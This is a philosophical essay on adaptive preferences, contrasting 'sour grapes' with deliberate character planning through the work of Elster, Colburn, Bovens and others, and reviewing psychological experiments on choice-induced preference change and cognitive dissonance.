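Marilyn Friedman raised a more serious difficulty in 1986. She described a woman raised to want to obey her husband. The woman has a strong desire not to wash the dishes, and an equally strong higher-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. According to the hierarchical account, she would become more autonomous by getting rid of her reluctance. Friedman thought this might be backwards, and that the woman could be more autonomous if she refused to wash the dishes and tried to revise her wish to be obedient.

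Colburn uses the case as an objection to Elster's criterion. Perhaps the wife wants to be obedient because her society offers an independent-minded woman almost nothing. Her higher-order wish is then an adaptive preference. If that wish removes her reluctance to wash the dishes, the result counts as character planning under the criterion, because a meta-preference has shaped a first-order preference. Psychologists can investigate whether people adapt in this way, but a definition should not rule it out. She might also suppress her reluctance without noticing, in which case the same change would count as sour grapes on the awareness reading.

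A defender of the hierarchical account could ask whether the wife endorses her wish to be obedient. But her upbringing may have taught her to endorse it, and the same doubt arises at every further level. The defender could instead require her higher-order wishes to have an acceptable history, but would then need to say what makes a history acceptable, which is the question Elster needed the theory to answer. Colburn suspects that hierarchical theories tacitly depend on some other idea of autonomy, since they don't explain why a desire should have authority just because it is about another desire.

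Elster had a partial reply. After mentioning the person addicted to will-power in Sen and Williams, he added that he was discussing changes in the degree of autonomy. He could therefore say that planning need not make a person autonomous, as long as it does not make her less autonomous. Planning may meet that condition for the person addicted to will-power, but this is doubtful for the wife in Friedman's example. Her reluctance to wash the dishes may be the one desire that her upbringing did not shape, and planning would remove it.

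Another of Colburn's examples is less damaging. He imagines a woman who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. He thinks she is planning her character without relying on a meta-preference. But anyone who sets out to acquire a taste wants to have that taste, and that want is a meta-preference even if hunger is the only reason for it.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

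Colburn's own solution begins with an account of autonomy. He follows Joseph Raz, who described the autonomous person as part author of his own life, and says that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Sour grapes interferes with the first part, deciding for oneself. Colburn then sets two conditions a person must meet to decide for herself.

The *endorsement condition* requires a person to be disposed to judge some things valuable if she reflects on what to pursue, but she need not have reflected. Colburn's example is a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever weighing it against a career in music. She knows that she could have been a musician, and she could explain her choice if asked, so she has implicitly endorsed her work.

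The *independence condition* requires that her reflection, if it took place, would be free from factors that limit how far she decides for herself. Colburn admits that this is vague. Parents, teachers and friends influence everybody's values, so we need a way to separate influences that subvert a person's judgment from those that improve it. Dworkin had asked for such a distinction but could not supply a general one.

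In what he describes as a partial answer, Colburn says that independence requires the absence of *covert influence*. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only so long as the person does not know about it. He compares someone who is committed to playing the harp with someone whom a cult has brainwashed. The harpist says that playing well is worthwhile, and an observer would explain his commitment the same way. The cult member says that she has seen the light, but an observer would explain her commitment by the brainwashing, without appealing to her account. She has not decided for herself what is valuable, because her commitment depends on an influence she could not acknowledge. Colburn also counts hypnosis and subliminal advertising as covert influences.

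An influence on a person is covert if it works only while he does not know about it. Many hidden influences are not covert, and we can tell the difference by imagining that somebody reveals them. If a doctor tells a hungry man that he wants lunch because his blood sugar is low, he will still want lunch, and for the same reason. If an old friend reminds the geneticist that a kind teacher first interested her in biology, she may simply agree. But if someone convinces La Fontaine's fox that he thinks the grapes are green only because he cannot reach them, he can no longer give their greenness as his reason for leaving them, so the influence on him was covert.

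Elster's residual definition gave no reason why sour grapes is bad beyond its already being on the list, and this supplies one. It also separates sour grapes from planning, since a planner knows why she is changing. And it explains why each of Elster's descriptions seemed plausible. Sour grapes bypasses the person's own explanation of her preference, which may be what he meant by "causal", and it has to be unconscious, unlike hunger, which is unconscious but doesn't have to be.

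The theory works less well for Elster's clear-sighted fox, who has no false belief about the grapes. If someone tells him that he lost his appetite because he couldn't reach them, he may agree and still not want them, since he never offered a reason that this news could undermine. The explanation was hidden from him, but it is still the right explanation now that he knows it, so by Colburn's definition it was not covert. Colburn could reply that the fox's appetite would have survived if he had understood at the time what was happening to it. That may be true, but it is a psychological claim, and Colburn needs it to hold in every case, because he says adaptive preference formation is always covert.

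Influence can also be objectionable when none of it is hidden. The wife in Friedman's example may know that her parents trained her to be obedient, and may be grateful to them for it. Colburn leaves open whether the absence of covert influence is enough for independence, and the wife's case suggests that it is not.

### Resigning oneself on purpose

People may also lose some autonomy when they shape their own preferences knowingly. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that this can happen when a person intentionally adopts a strategy of "self-abnegating resignation to oppressive necessity".

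Suppose a husband forbids his wife to work or to see her friends, and she has nowhere else to go. She realises that her longing for an independent life is making her miserable, and she resolves to stop longing for it. Every morning she reminds herself of the troubles independent women have, and in the evenings she reads books in praise of submission. After two years the longing has gone. She intended this change, was aware of it throughout, and acted on a meta-preference. By all the criteria so far, this would be character planning. But it is hard to believe that she is now as autonomous as the woman who joined a choir after a disappointment at work.

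Zimmerman (2000), who largely accepts Frankfurt's theory, had found a similar problem in it. In *Making Do*, he worries that the theory implies a doctrine he attributes to the later Stoics, that a person acts freely if she brings herself to want what is feasible. If freedom requires only agreement between higher and lower desires, the wife can free herself by getting rid of the desires her husband frustrates, a consequence Zimmerman calls morally repellent. He thinks Frankfurt could accept a modest addition that would take into account how someone now deals with past manipulation and why he is trying to identify wholeheartedly with his desires.

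A person's reason for changing herself does seem relevant. Zimmerman contrasts self-abnegation with projects of character building guided by the person's own values, though he says the contrast remains unclear. Colburn similarly suggests that planning can support autonomy as long as the person would, on reflection, approve of the character she is aiming at. The wife might not meet this requirement, because she may see nothing admirable in submission and only want the pain to stop. But if she values peace of mind, as the Stoics did, she might meet it.

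One possible test is whether the wife would still want to be submissive if she were free to leave, but it would also condemn the kind of planning that Elster wants to defend. A committed Stoic would pass, because a Stoic would want the same character in any circumstances. Epictetus, who had been a slave, and Marcus Aurelius, an emperor, recommended much the same attitude to life. The wife would probably fail, because she would abandon her plan if she could leave. But the woman in the choir would fail too, because she would not have tried to lose interest in the promotion if she had got it.

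A more promising difference is what each woman has left afterwards. Wieland's *The Abnegated Self* describes a self-abnegating person as lacking contact with her own agency, and allows that this can be voluntary. She can still give reasons for what she does, but the reasons are someone else's. The woman in the choir gave up one ambition and can form others, whereas the wife gave up the wish to direct her own life and may no longer notice or care if a chance to leave appears. If this is why her case is worse, we have to consider which desires a person gives up as well as how, and Elster's criteria cover only how.

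Elster has a practical test that would raise a doubt about the wife. He suggests in Sen and Williams that if someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, and knows she is also free not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. The wife is free only to stay at home, so her wish to stay fails the test. But failing does not prove that a want is adaptive, since Elster makes an exception for wants a person has shaped deliberately, as the wife did.

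### Two mixed cases

Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God, because believers gain a great deal if God exists and lose nothing if he does not. Some readers would accept this argument and still be unable to believe. Pascal advised them to act as though they already believed, by taking holy water and going to Mass, and to expect belief to follow. If a man takes this advice and is a sincere believer ten years later, habit has produced the belief he planned to acquire.

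In the other case, the preference changes without a plan. A nurse once wanted to be a doctor, but no medical school would take her, and for years she has said that medicine never really appealed to her. Then she reads in her old diary that she wanted nothing else until the week of the last rejection, and that she stopped caring within a month, though she had learned nothing new about the work. She accepts that her preference is adaptive, but she still doesn't want to be a doctor.

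| | Pascal's convert | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the change? | Yes, though habit completed it | No |
| Was the person aware of it? | At the start, but perhaps not at the end | Not when it happened, but she is now |
| Did a meta-preference shape the result? | Yes, he wanted to believe | Not originally, but one may sustain it now |
| Was the influence covert? | The decision was open, but the last step may not have been | Perhaps at first, but not any longer |

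Pascal's convert counts as a planner if what matters is his intention or his meta-preference. But Bovens points out that once the man has decided to act like a believer, the rest works just as cognitive dissonance does. He sees himself behaving as if he believed, needs to explain this to himself, and brings his beliefs into line with his behaviour. Elster thought a mechanism of this kind could produce sour grapes, so the planner has deliberately started the process that Elster contrasts with planning.

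Colburn's theory has trouble with the last step. Asked why he believes, the convert will probably talk about God, while an observer would mention the plan. The convert cannot wholly agree with the observer because, as Bovens says, it makes little sense for him to infer that there is a God from religious practices that he took up only to convince himself of it. Colburn allows a planner to use covert means, and even to ask someone else to apply them, as long as the decision to do so is not itself covert. The convert therefore still counts as a character planner. But he cannot comfortably acknowledge the real explanation of his belief, which was Colburn's complaint about the fox.

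Bovens gives a parallel example about taste. A man who dislikes dry white wine joins his friends' tasting parties, acts as if he enjoys the wine, and comes to like it through repeated exposure. He can know exactly how this happened and still enjoy the wine. Learning that habit alone produced a belief is a reason to doubt it, because to believe something is to take it to be true, but a liking for wine doesn't need evidence to support it.

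Elster could use this difference in his reply, since he holds desires and beliefs to different standards. The convert's wish to believe may be autonomous even though his belief is not well grounded in evidence, which seems right. Elster could also doubt that there are many such converts. Belief may be one of Elster's by-product states, and *Sour grapes* warns that we too readily attribute such states to someone's efforts to produce them.

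Whether the nurse's preference is adaptive depends on whether a criterion applies to how it formed or to how she holds it now. On the causal reading, it will always count as adaptive, because nobody intended the change when it happened and nothing she does later can alter that. This is correct about the preference's origin but is little help in deciding whether the preference is now her own. Bovens's 1992 criterion would avoid the question by requiring only that her present preferences be coherent.

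Other philosophers have proposed tests that fit the nurse's case better. Breakey reports Donald Bruckner's view that we should ask whether a person could autonomously *retain* a preference, even if she did not acquire it autonomously. John Christman, quoted in Weimer's *Beyond History*, asks whether she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on the process that produced it. The nurse has reflected and feels no alienation, so she passes Christman's test. Weimer objects that a person's reaction depends on her present state of mind, so two people with identical minds would react identically even if mind control had produced only one of those minds. The nurse's adaptation raises a milder version of this worry. She may have come to distrust ambition in general during the same month, in which case she would be judging one adaptive preference by another.

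Colburn's answer is perhaps the most natural. In discussing subliminal advertising, he says that once a person learns of the influence, the explanation of her preference has to change. She may find independent reasons for it, or she may repudiate it. If the nurse now says that she likes knowing her patients and getting home by six, and these are her real reasons, her preference has become autonomous. But she might have no such reasons and still not repudiate the preference. Like the clear-sighted fox, she might know that disappointment ended her interest and not mind. Nothing would then be hidden from her, yet it would be odd to say that she had decided for herself.

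Elster's practical test allows a preference to become autonomous later, although his residual definition rules this out because the mechanism that produced the preference stays on his list. Suppose a medical school offers the nurse a place. If her old ambition comes back at once, she had only been suppressing it, and Breakey thinks this often happens in the cases Elster describes. If she declines, knowing that she could accept, Elster would conclude that necessity has not shaped her preference. That doesn't follow, because she might decline out of habits of mind that formed while medicine was closed to her.

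## Can the difference be read off the preferences themselves?

The nurse could find out from her diary when and why she stopped wanting to be a doctor, but few people keep such a record. An outsider who wonders whether someone's preferences are adaptive usually knows only what that person wants now, perhaps what they wanted before, and what they could have had at each time. Elster did not think this was enough, and he admitted in Sen and Williams that direct evidence about how a want formed is usually unavailable. He still looked for indirect evidence in the pattern of a person's wants, and Bovens later tried to define the difference by such a pattern.

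### Being free to do otherwise

Elster's first test came out of his attempt to define freedom. He had no criterion for autonomous wants, but he thought he could at least rule out adaptive ones by asking whether a person knows she is free to do what she wants and free not to. The wife who resigned herself to staying at home fails this test. A woman who wants to go to church passes it if she knows she is free to go or stay away. If the law compels her to attend, her willingness could be either devotion or resignation. Elster concludes that a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things she wants to do, is free to do, and is free not to do.

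For the test to work, a churchgoer has to know that she is free to stay away, because people adapt to what they believe. If she wrongly thinks that attendance is compulsory, she may have resigned herself to a law that does not exist. The test also rules out only necessity as the source of her wish to go to church. She may have acquired the wish through snobbery, or someone else may have planted it.

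Elster finds some weaker evidence in wants that a person cannot satisfy. Suppose two women both willingly attend a compulsory church. One also wants to emigrate and to start a newspaper, though the law forbids both. The other wants nothing that she is not allowed to have. The first woman does not generally trim her wants to fit her options, so her wish to attend church is more likely to be her own. Elster accepts the odd consequence that, other things being equal, a person with more wants she cannot satisfy is more likely to be free. But people may adapt in one part of life and not in another. The first woman may have given in about church to save her energy for the newspaper.

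As the nurse's case showed, someone who is free to do otherwise today may have formed her want when she was not. The test is also weak because it deals with a want for one thing, while a preference compares two. Suppose a man can work on his town's fishing boats or in its cannery. He wants to work on the boats and knows he is free to refuse, so he passes the test. But he once wanted to teach, and he now prefers the boats to teaching only because nobody would train him as a teacher. Being free not to fish does not make him free to teach. A stricter test could ask whether he is free to take the option he has turned against. He would fail that test, but so would a neighbour who has never liked the idea of teaching.

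Elster finds a related difficulty when he turns from freedom to welfare. People can nearly always decline to consume something, so knowing that a woman could leave her dinner helps little in explaining why she likes it. Here he relies on probabilities. Wants are more likely to be adaptive when the feasible set is small and when they do not reach far beyond it. Even when the feasible set is large, he thinks we may be suspicious if the best option a person can get is also the one she would choose from all options.

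The strength of this sign depends on how many options are open. Suppose there are 50 careers, and people's natural favourites are spread evenly among them. In a town where only 2 careers are open, we would expect about 4 people in 100 to have a favourite they could enter. If 60 in 100 say their own career is the best of all, something has probably changed the minds of most of them. In a city where 40 careers are open, we would expect about 80 in 100 to have a favourite that is open to them, so the same answer from 60 would be no evidence of adaptation. The town's figure is fairly good evidence about the town as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one person in it, who may be among the 4 whose natural favourite was open, or may have planned her character, as Elster points out.

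### When the options change

If we know what someone wanted both before and after her options changed, we can use a more exact test, which Elster proposes "quite tentatively" as a condition of autonomy. It uses two notions that Strohmaier and Messerli explain with everyday examples in *Preference Change* (2023). A person *strictly prefers* hiking to watching a film if she wants to hike more. She is *indifferent* between them if she wants both equally.

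Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets. Write x P₁ y if a person strictly prefers x to y when S₁ is her feasible set, and x P₂ y if she does so when it is S₂. Elster's condition is that there should be no two options for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A change in what she can get may therefore make her stop or start caring which of two things she has, but it may not reverse a strict preference. This applies to every pair of options, including pairs unrelated to the change. In Elster's example, when the fox turns away from the grapes, he should not also reverse his preference for raspberries over strawberries. The condition concerns only the form of the two rankings, so it stays close to the thin theory of rationality.

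Elster gives reasons for the changes he permits. A woman who can no longer afford a house and has to live in a flat may come to like flats as much as houses, which is a sensible upgrading of what she can have. She may stop distinguishing between detached and terraced houses, since she can buy neither. And she may begin to care which floor a flat is on, though all flats once seemed the same to her. But if she comes to prefer flats to houses, she has adjusted further than she needed to. If she used to prefer detached houses to terraced ones and now prefers terraced ones, Elster would call the change "blatantly irrational", because the move gave her no reason to reorder the houses.

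Elster's main example is a man who enters a prison camp. While free, he would rather be a civilian than a prisoner, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he can only be a prisoner or a guard. Elster describes two ways the man's ranking might change.

| | Before the camp | In the camp, after adapting | In the camp, as a Stoic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he can be | civilian, prisoner or guard | prisoner or guard | prisoner or guard |
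| First choice | civilian | guard | civilian and prisoner, equally |
| Next | prisoner | civilian | guard |
| Last | guard | prisoner | |

The man who adapts still prefers civilian life to a prisoner's, but he has reversed the other two comparisons. He now ranks the guard above both the prisoner and the civilian, so he violates the condition. The Stoic does not violate it, because his preference for civilian life over a prisoner's has only given way to indifference, and Elster credits him with real self-mastery. Elster's sign, that a man's favourite option is feasible, cannot separate these two men, because in every column the man can have his first choice or something he likes equally well, including the column in which he is free.

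The example may owe some of its force to our disapproval of guards. Suppose a café customer prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa. The tea runs out, and he now prefers cocoa to tea and tea to coffee. His preferences have changed in the same way as the adapted prisoner's. This is strange, but few people would call it a loss of autonomy. The prisoner disturbs us partly because he wants to join the people who run the camp, and the condition doesn't depend on what the preferences are for.

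Elster finds reversals outside the camp too. A labourer who has moved to the city may come to prefer the mechanised kinds of farming he used to rank last. Elster says modernisation also changes the order in which old occupations are ranked by prestige, as well as adding new ones.

### Who passes and who fails

Elster's labourer may have had a good reason to change his mind about machines. Perhaps he disliked mechanised farming because he thought machines broke down constantly and maimed the people who used them. After a year in a factory, he knows how to maintain an engine and how much lifting it saves. He has reversed a strict preference, so he fails the condition, even though Elster wants to give extra weight to preferences that come from learning.

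Elster could reply that the condition applies only when a person's options change and her information does not. That would excuse the labourer, since moving to the city changed both. But before applying the condition, we would have to find out whether he had learned something, which means asking again how his preference formed. The same doubt affects part of the prison-camp example. The prisoner may have found life as a prisoner much worse than he had imagined, which could explain why he would now rather be a guard. It is harder to see what he could have learned in the camp that would make him prefer a guard's life to a civilian's.

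Some people also meet the condition when they should fail it. The woman in the earlier example gave a value of 5 to the job she had and 10 to a job she could not get. In the table below, either an unnoticed drive or a deliberate plan changes one of those values.

| What changed her valuation | Job she has | Job she cannot get | Does she meet Elster's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 10 | |
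| A drive that overshoots | 5 | 4 | No |
| A drive that stops at indifference | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| A plan that stops at indifference | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| A plan that goes further | 11 | 10 | No |

The drive that stopped at 5 worked the same way as the one that went on to 4, and she noticed neither. A fox who drifts into indifference about grapes also meets the condition, even though he never noticed the change. A planner, on the other hand, can fail it. If the woman who joined the choir comes to love her evenings so much that she would now refuse the promotion, she has reversed a strict preference. The condition therefore measures how far someone's ranking moved without identifying the process that moved it. It would separate foxes from planners only if foxes always reversed their preferences and planners never did, and Elster claims only that they tend to.

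A violation also doesn't show which of the two rankings is suspect. A girl who has grown up where girls do not go to school might prefer helping at home to studying. If a school opens and within a month she strictly prefers studying, her preference has reversed, but most people would think she had adapted before the school opened, not afterwards. Elster distinguishes *readaptation* to a new feasible set from *release*, in which a person stops adapting altogether. He takes it as proof of release if her favourite option is now one she can't get, such as a university place that nobody would give her. If she wants only the school, she would not count as released, because his only other sign of release is that no strict preference has reversed, and hers has.

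Many economists hold that we learn what people prefer from what they choose. On this *revealed preference* view, as Strohmaier and Messerli explain it, someone strictly prefers one option to another if she never chooses the other when both are available. But nobody in the camp can choose between being a guard and being a civilian, so the prisoner's choices cannot reveal how he ranks them. Opening the gates to see what he does would change his feasible set, and perhaps his ranking too. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states, and Elster's condition needs some view of that kind. In practice, an investigator would have to ask people how they rank things they cannot have, and someone who has adapted without noticing may not remember ranking them differently.

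### Reasons for the ranking

In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens proposes that only planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. Applying this criterion does not require a record of what she wanted before. Coherence here has to mean more than the consistency that the thin theory requires, since the clear-sighted fox is consistent.

For Bovens, the incoherence is between a person's ranking of particular things and her reasons for it. As Colburn reports the proposal, sour grapes changes a preference between *tokens* (particular options, such as this job and that one) without any reasoning about *types* (kinds of options, such as jobs with responsibility). A planner typically adjusts the reasons behind her ranking too.

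Suppose an employee cares about responsibility twice as much as leisure. He scores the top job 5 for responsibility and 1 for leisure, and his present job 2 and 4. The top job is then worth (2 × 5) + (1 × 1) = 11 to him, and his present job (2 × 2) + (1 × 4) = 8. He fails to get the top job and decides that he prefers his present one. If he still cares about responsibility twice as much as leisure, and his scores for the jobs haven't changed, his new preference conflicts with his own reasons, which still favor the top job.

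A planner in his position would try to change her weights. She might take up painting, find that free afternoons matter to her more than she had realised, and come to care about leisure twice as much as responsibility. For her the top job is now worth (1 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 7 and her present job (1 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 10. She ranks the two jobs as he does, but her reasons support the ranking.

An outsider could tell the difference by asking about other choices. If the employee would apply at once for a similar top job at another firm, or would urge his daughter to take one, he still values responsibility as much as he always did. The planner's new weights, by contrast, should affect all her choices between work and leisure. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a constraint of this kind on how preferences ought to change. Someone who no longer cares that philosophy is an intellectual pursuit should perhaps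 come to prefer carpentry as a career, but probably not mathematical logic, which is just as intellectual.

Bovens's criterion does better here than Elster's condition. The planner with the paintbrush violates Elster's condition because she has reversed a strict preference, yet her preferences are coherent. A fox who has drifted into indifference about these grapes while liking sweet fruit as much as ever meets Elster's condition, but Bovens can still fault his preferences as incoherent.

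According to Colburn, Zimmerman objects that Bovens is wrong to concentrate on the content of preferences, and that doing so leads him to ignore some important forms of adaptation. Colburn sets the proposal aside for the same reasons. The employee's adaptation could go further, for example. Over several months, without noticing, he could come to care about leisure twice as much as responsibility, stop wanting top jobs anywhere, and advise his daughter against them. Because his adaptation was thorough, his weights would now match the planner's and his preferences would be as coherent as hers, so he would pass Bovens's test.

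This case may not be unusual. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, reads Elster as saying that problematic adaptation involves a retroactive change in the weights a person gives to the attributes of her options. If so, people with ordinary sour grapes may have coherent preferences. The preferences of the wife who deliberately resigned herself to her husband's rule would also be coherent, since after two years she had changed her reasons along with her wants.

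Bovens could reply that he was describing typical cases. Incoherence would then be a useful symptom of sour grapes, although its absence would prove little. This is reasonable, but he would have to give up the claim that coherence is what distinguishes character planning from sour grapes.

Eftekhari's paper suggests a better reply. People usually have reasons for the weights they give things, and the error can lie in changing the weights when those reasons haven't changed. In one of Eftekhari's examples, someone choosing between two cars puts fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because she drives a long way to work. The more efficient car then becomes unavailable. Her drive is as long as before, so she has no new reason to care less about fuel efficiency. If she does come to care less about it, she has made a mistake in reasoning, even though her new weights match her new ranking of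 the cars. Eftekhari thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they change their view of what an option is like because they cannot have it, as La Fontaine's fox did.

Eftekhari accepts that a woman deciding what to do all things considered can sensibly stop pursuing an option because it is out of reach. Some people, though, may reasonably persist with a hopeless aim because giving it up would betray their deepest values. Eftekhari compares the woman who stops with a dieter who finds a dessert better in every particular way but refuses it because of her long-term plans. The dieter need not pretend that it would taste bad. In the same way, the employee could stop applying for the top job without deciding that it is not worth having.

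This reply works for the employee whose weights changed without his noticing, as long as he had reasons for the old weights and those reasons still hold. If he cared about responsibility because he thought he could run the firm more fairly than his superiors did, he probably still thinks so, and we can ask him why it no longer matters. The reply helps less with preferences that rest on no further reason. The fox's fondness for sweet fruit may simply be a taste, and if it fades completely, the fox has no remaining attitude that conflicts with its loss.

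The reply also comes close to abandoning Bovens's aim. The planner cares more about leisure because she started to paint, and she started to paint because she could not get the promotion. On Eftekhari's view, the fact that she could not get it cannot itself be her reason for valuing leisure. She can answer that it was only her reason for trying something new, and that she values her afternoons because of what she does with them. That answer seems to me honest and adequate.

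But to know whether it is true, we have to know what led her to change her weights, and we cannot learn that from her present preferences.

### Models of changing preferences

Economists and logicians have since tried to model preferences that depend on a person's situation. Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, found that existing theories of preference change did not account well for adaptive preferences. He compared three models of them and highlighted the problem of relating decisions that people make in different situations. Elster's condition faces this problem because it counts "being a guard" as the same option for a civilian who imagines it and for a prisoner who watches guards every day. If these are different options, the prisoner may not have reversed any preference.

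Elster borrowed the example of the woman who trades away her goods from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who later developed a full theory of adaptive preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), von Weizsäcker models a person's preferences as depending on what she currently consumes. He calls them adaptive if they are conservative, meaning that she tends to resist a change but, once it has happened, gets used to the new position and resists leaving it. He does not require the process to be unconscious, so his sense of "adaptive" is wider than Elster's.

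A simplified example illustrates his idea. Two baskets of goods, A and B, are each worth 10 to a woman apart from habit, and she adds 2 points to whichever she is used to. While she has A, she values A at 12 and B at 10. Once she is used to B, she values B at 12 and A at 10. She has reversed a strict preference and so violates Elster's condition, but nobody can exploit her. She will give up a basket only for one whose underlying value is more than 2 points higher, so every voluntary trade raises the underlying value of what she has, and no series of trades can bring her back to the basket she started with.

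If she instead subtracted 2 points from whatever she was used to, she would pay a little to swap A for B and soon, once she was used to B, pay a little to swap back. Repeated swaps could ruin her, like the novelty lover who traded away her goods.

Von Weizsäcker proves a general version of this. Under certain technical assumptions, people with adaptive preferences never end up back where they started through a series of steps that each look like an improvement at the time. Conversely, he proves that if no such circle is possible, and what a person ends up buying on a given budget does not depend on her initial tastes, then her preferences are adaptive. In that case a fixed measure, which he calls a quasi-utility function, shows which baskets she could reach from which others by a series of improvements, even though her tastes change along the way. In later work he argues that adaptive preferences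 have survival value because people who have them are harder to exploit.

These results count against treating every preference reversal as a sign of irrationality, since conservative people regularly reverse their preferences without being harmed in trade. But the results do not help distinguish the fox from the planner, because both may grow attached to what they have and be impossible to exploit.

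Costella (2020), in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, proposes a test that might do more. She doubts that autonomy is a good criterion of rationality and looks instead at how people value their opportunities. She thinks that adaptation is irrational when it leads a person to strictly prefer the opportunities in her final, restricted set of options to those in the set she started with, which she calls an *opportunity pump*. This has happened to a nurse who is glad that no medical school would take her, but not to one who is content with nursing and would still like to have had the choice of medicine.

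Costella's proposal met familiar objections when she presented it at a conference. Her example was a man who takes a job in consultancy after the deadlines for his other options have passed. One commenter, Pete Faulconbridge, pointed out that we cannot infer that the man prefers consultancy, since it was his only remaining option. Another, Olof Leffler, thought that what is wrong with an adaptive preference depends at least partly on how it formed.

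Precommitment gives some support to Leffler's view. Ulysses at the mast also prefers fewer options to more, and he is not irrational, because he knows what he would do if his hands were free. Costella could answer that Ulysses wanted fewer options before he was tied up, so his preference did not come from adapting. But a passing sailor who only saw him tied to the mast and heard him say he was glad of the ropes could not tell whether he had chosen them without asking the crew.

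## Do people downgrade what they cannot have, and do they notice?

Elster ran no experiments, but psychologists can test several of his claims about sour grapes: that people think less of an option because they cannot have it, that they tend to overshoot, that their wants often change again if the option comes back, and that they notice none of this. There is far more evidence for the first claim than for the others, but much of it comes from people who turned an option down rather than people who, like the fox, could not have it.

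### Options people turn down

The American psychologist Jack Brehm published the first experiment of this kind in 1956. In his method, the free-choice paradigm, a participant rates or ranks a set of goods, chooses between two that she placed close together, and then rates or ranks the whole set again. Usually the chosen good moves up and the rejected one moves down, which psychologists call a *spread*. According to Festinger's dissonance theory, she feels discomfort because the rejected good's attractions clash with her having rejected it, so she comes to like it less.

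For about fifty years, psychologists took the spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the method would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed, because a ranking only roughly measures what someone likes and her choice gives more information about it.

Suppose 100 people rank fifteen posters, and each puts poster A two places above poster B. In fact, 75 of them prefer A by four places and the other 25 prefer B by four places, so the two-place gap is right on average but wrong for each person. Everyone then chooses whichever of the two she really prefers, and her second ranking happens to be accurate.

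| | The 75 who like A better | The 25 who like B better |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A ahead by 2 | A ahead by 2 |
| Choice | A | B |
| Second ranking | A ahead by 4 | B ahead by 4 |
| Apparent gain for the chosen poster | 2 | 6 |

The average gain is (75 × 2 + 25 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3 places, though nobody has changed her mind about either poster. Researchers often added a control group that ranked the goods twice without choosing, but they left out the people who had chosen against their first ranking, here the 25, and compared the rest with the whole control group. A gains 2 places among the 75 and none in the control group, so choosing still seems to have had an effect when it had none.

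Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one with the same rating. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which the researchers compared with 50%. But suppose a child has slight preferences among stickers A, B and C. If she picks A over B, her order is probably ABC, ACB or CAB, and B comes before C in only one of these. We should therefore expect her to choose B over C about 33% of the time, even if rejecting B did not affect how much she liked it.

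To test their argument, Chen and Risen asked 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking. The other half chose after it, when the choice could no longer affect how they ranked the prints. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one among the early choosers and 1.75 among the late choosers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, they found a statistically significant effect of choosing.

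In their second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places for early choosers and 0.94 for late ones, a difference of roughly 0.38 standard deviations. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 6 times in 100, so choosing may have changed some preferences after all.

Later studies with better controls suggest that choosing does change preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoid the problem, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. The effect is modest. In a comparison of two groups, a random person who had chosen would show more spread than a random person who had not about 61 times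 in 100, compared with 50 if choosing had no effect.

One way to avoid the problem is a "blind" choice, in which, as *When Flexibility Is Stable* explains, participants believe they are choosing between two options but are not, so their supposed choice reveals nothing about their tastes. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, though they recovered part of it. This does little to rescue the older experiments, because Chen and Risen's late choosers showed a spread that their choice could not have caused.

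The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered online experiment that found no sign of the effect in decisions about risk.

Even where the effect is real, the person could have had either option, so she is more like Elster's woman choosing between two flats than like the fox.

### Writing against one's own view

Psychologists have also tested dissonance theory through *induced compliance*, in which they ask people to write an essay in favour of a position they reject. The experimenter reminds some participants that they are free to refuse and instructs the others to write. According to the theory, those who feel free cannot blame the essay on the instruction, so they should feel more discomfort and move further towards the view they defended.

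Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tried this with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people per group and found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In the larger study, reminding people of their freedom made no significant difference to their attitudes. People who had written against their own view did differ from people who had written on a neutral topic, but perhaps their own arguments had persuaded them.

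The replication team accepts, in *When replication fails* (2024), that one failed method does not refute the whole theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalyses the team's data using participants' reports of how free they had felt, and finds that these interacted with writing against one's own view. But the experimenters had not assigned people to feel free, and someone who has come to agree with her essay may well remember writing it more willingly. A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks for evidence outside the laboratory, in military conscription, fraternity hazing and the archives on *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger's book about a doomsday cult.

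The failed replication is less of a problem for Elster than it first appears, because it found no effect of free choice, and the fox had no choice about losing the grapes. But this also means that Elster borrowed a theory psychologists had tested mainly on people justifying their own actions, and assumed it would also explain how people respond to things that happen to them.

### Options people cannot have

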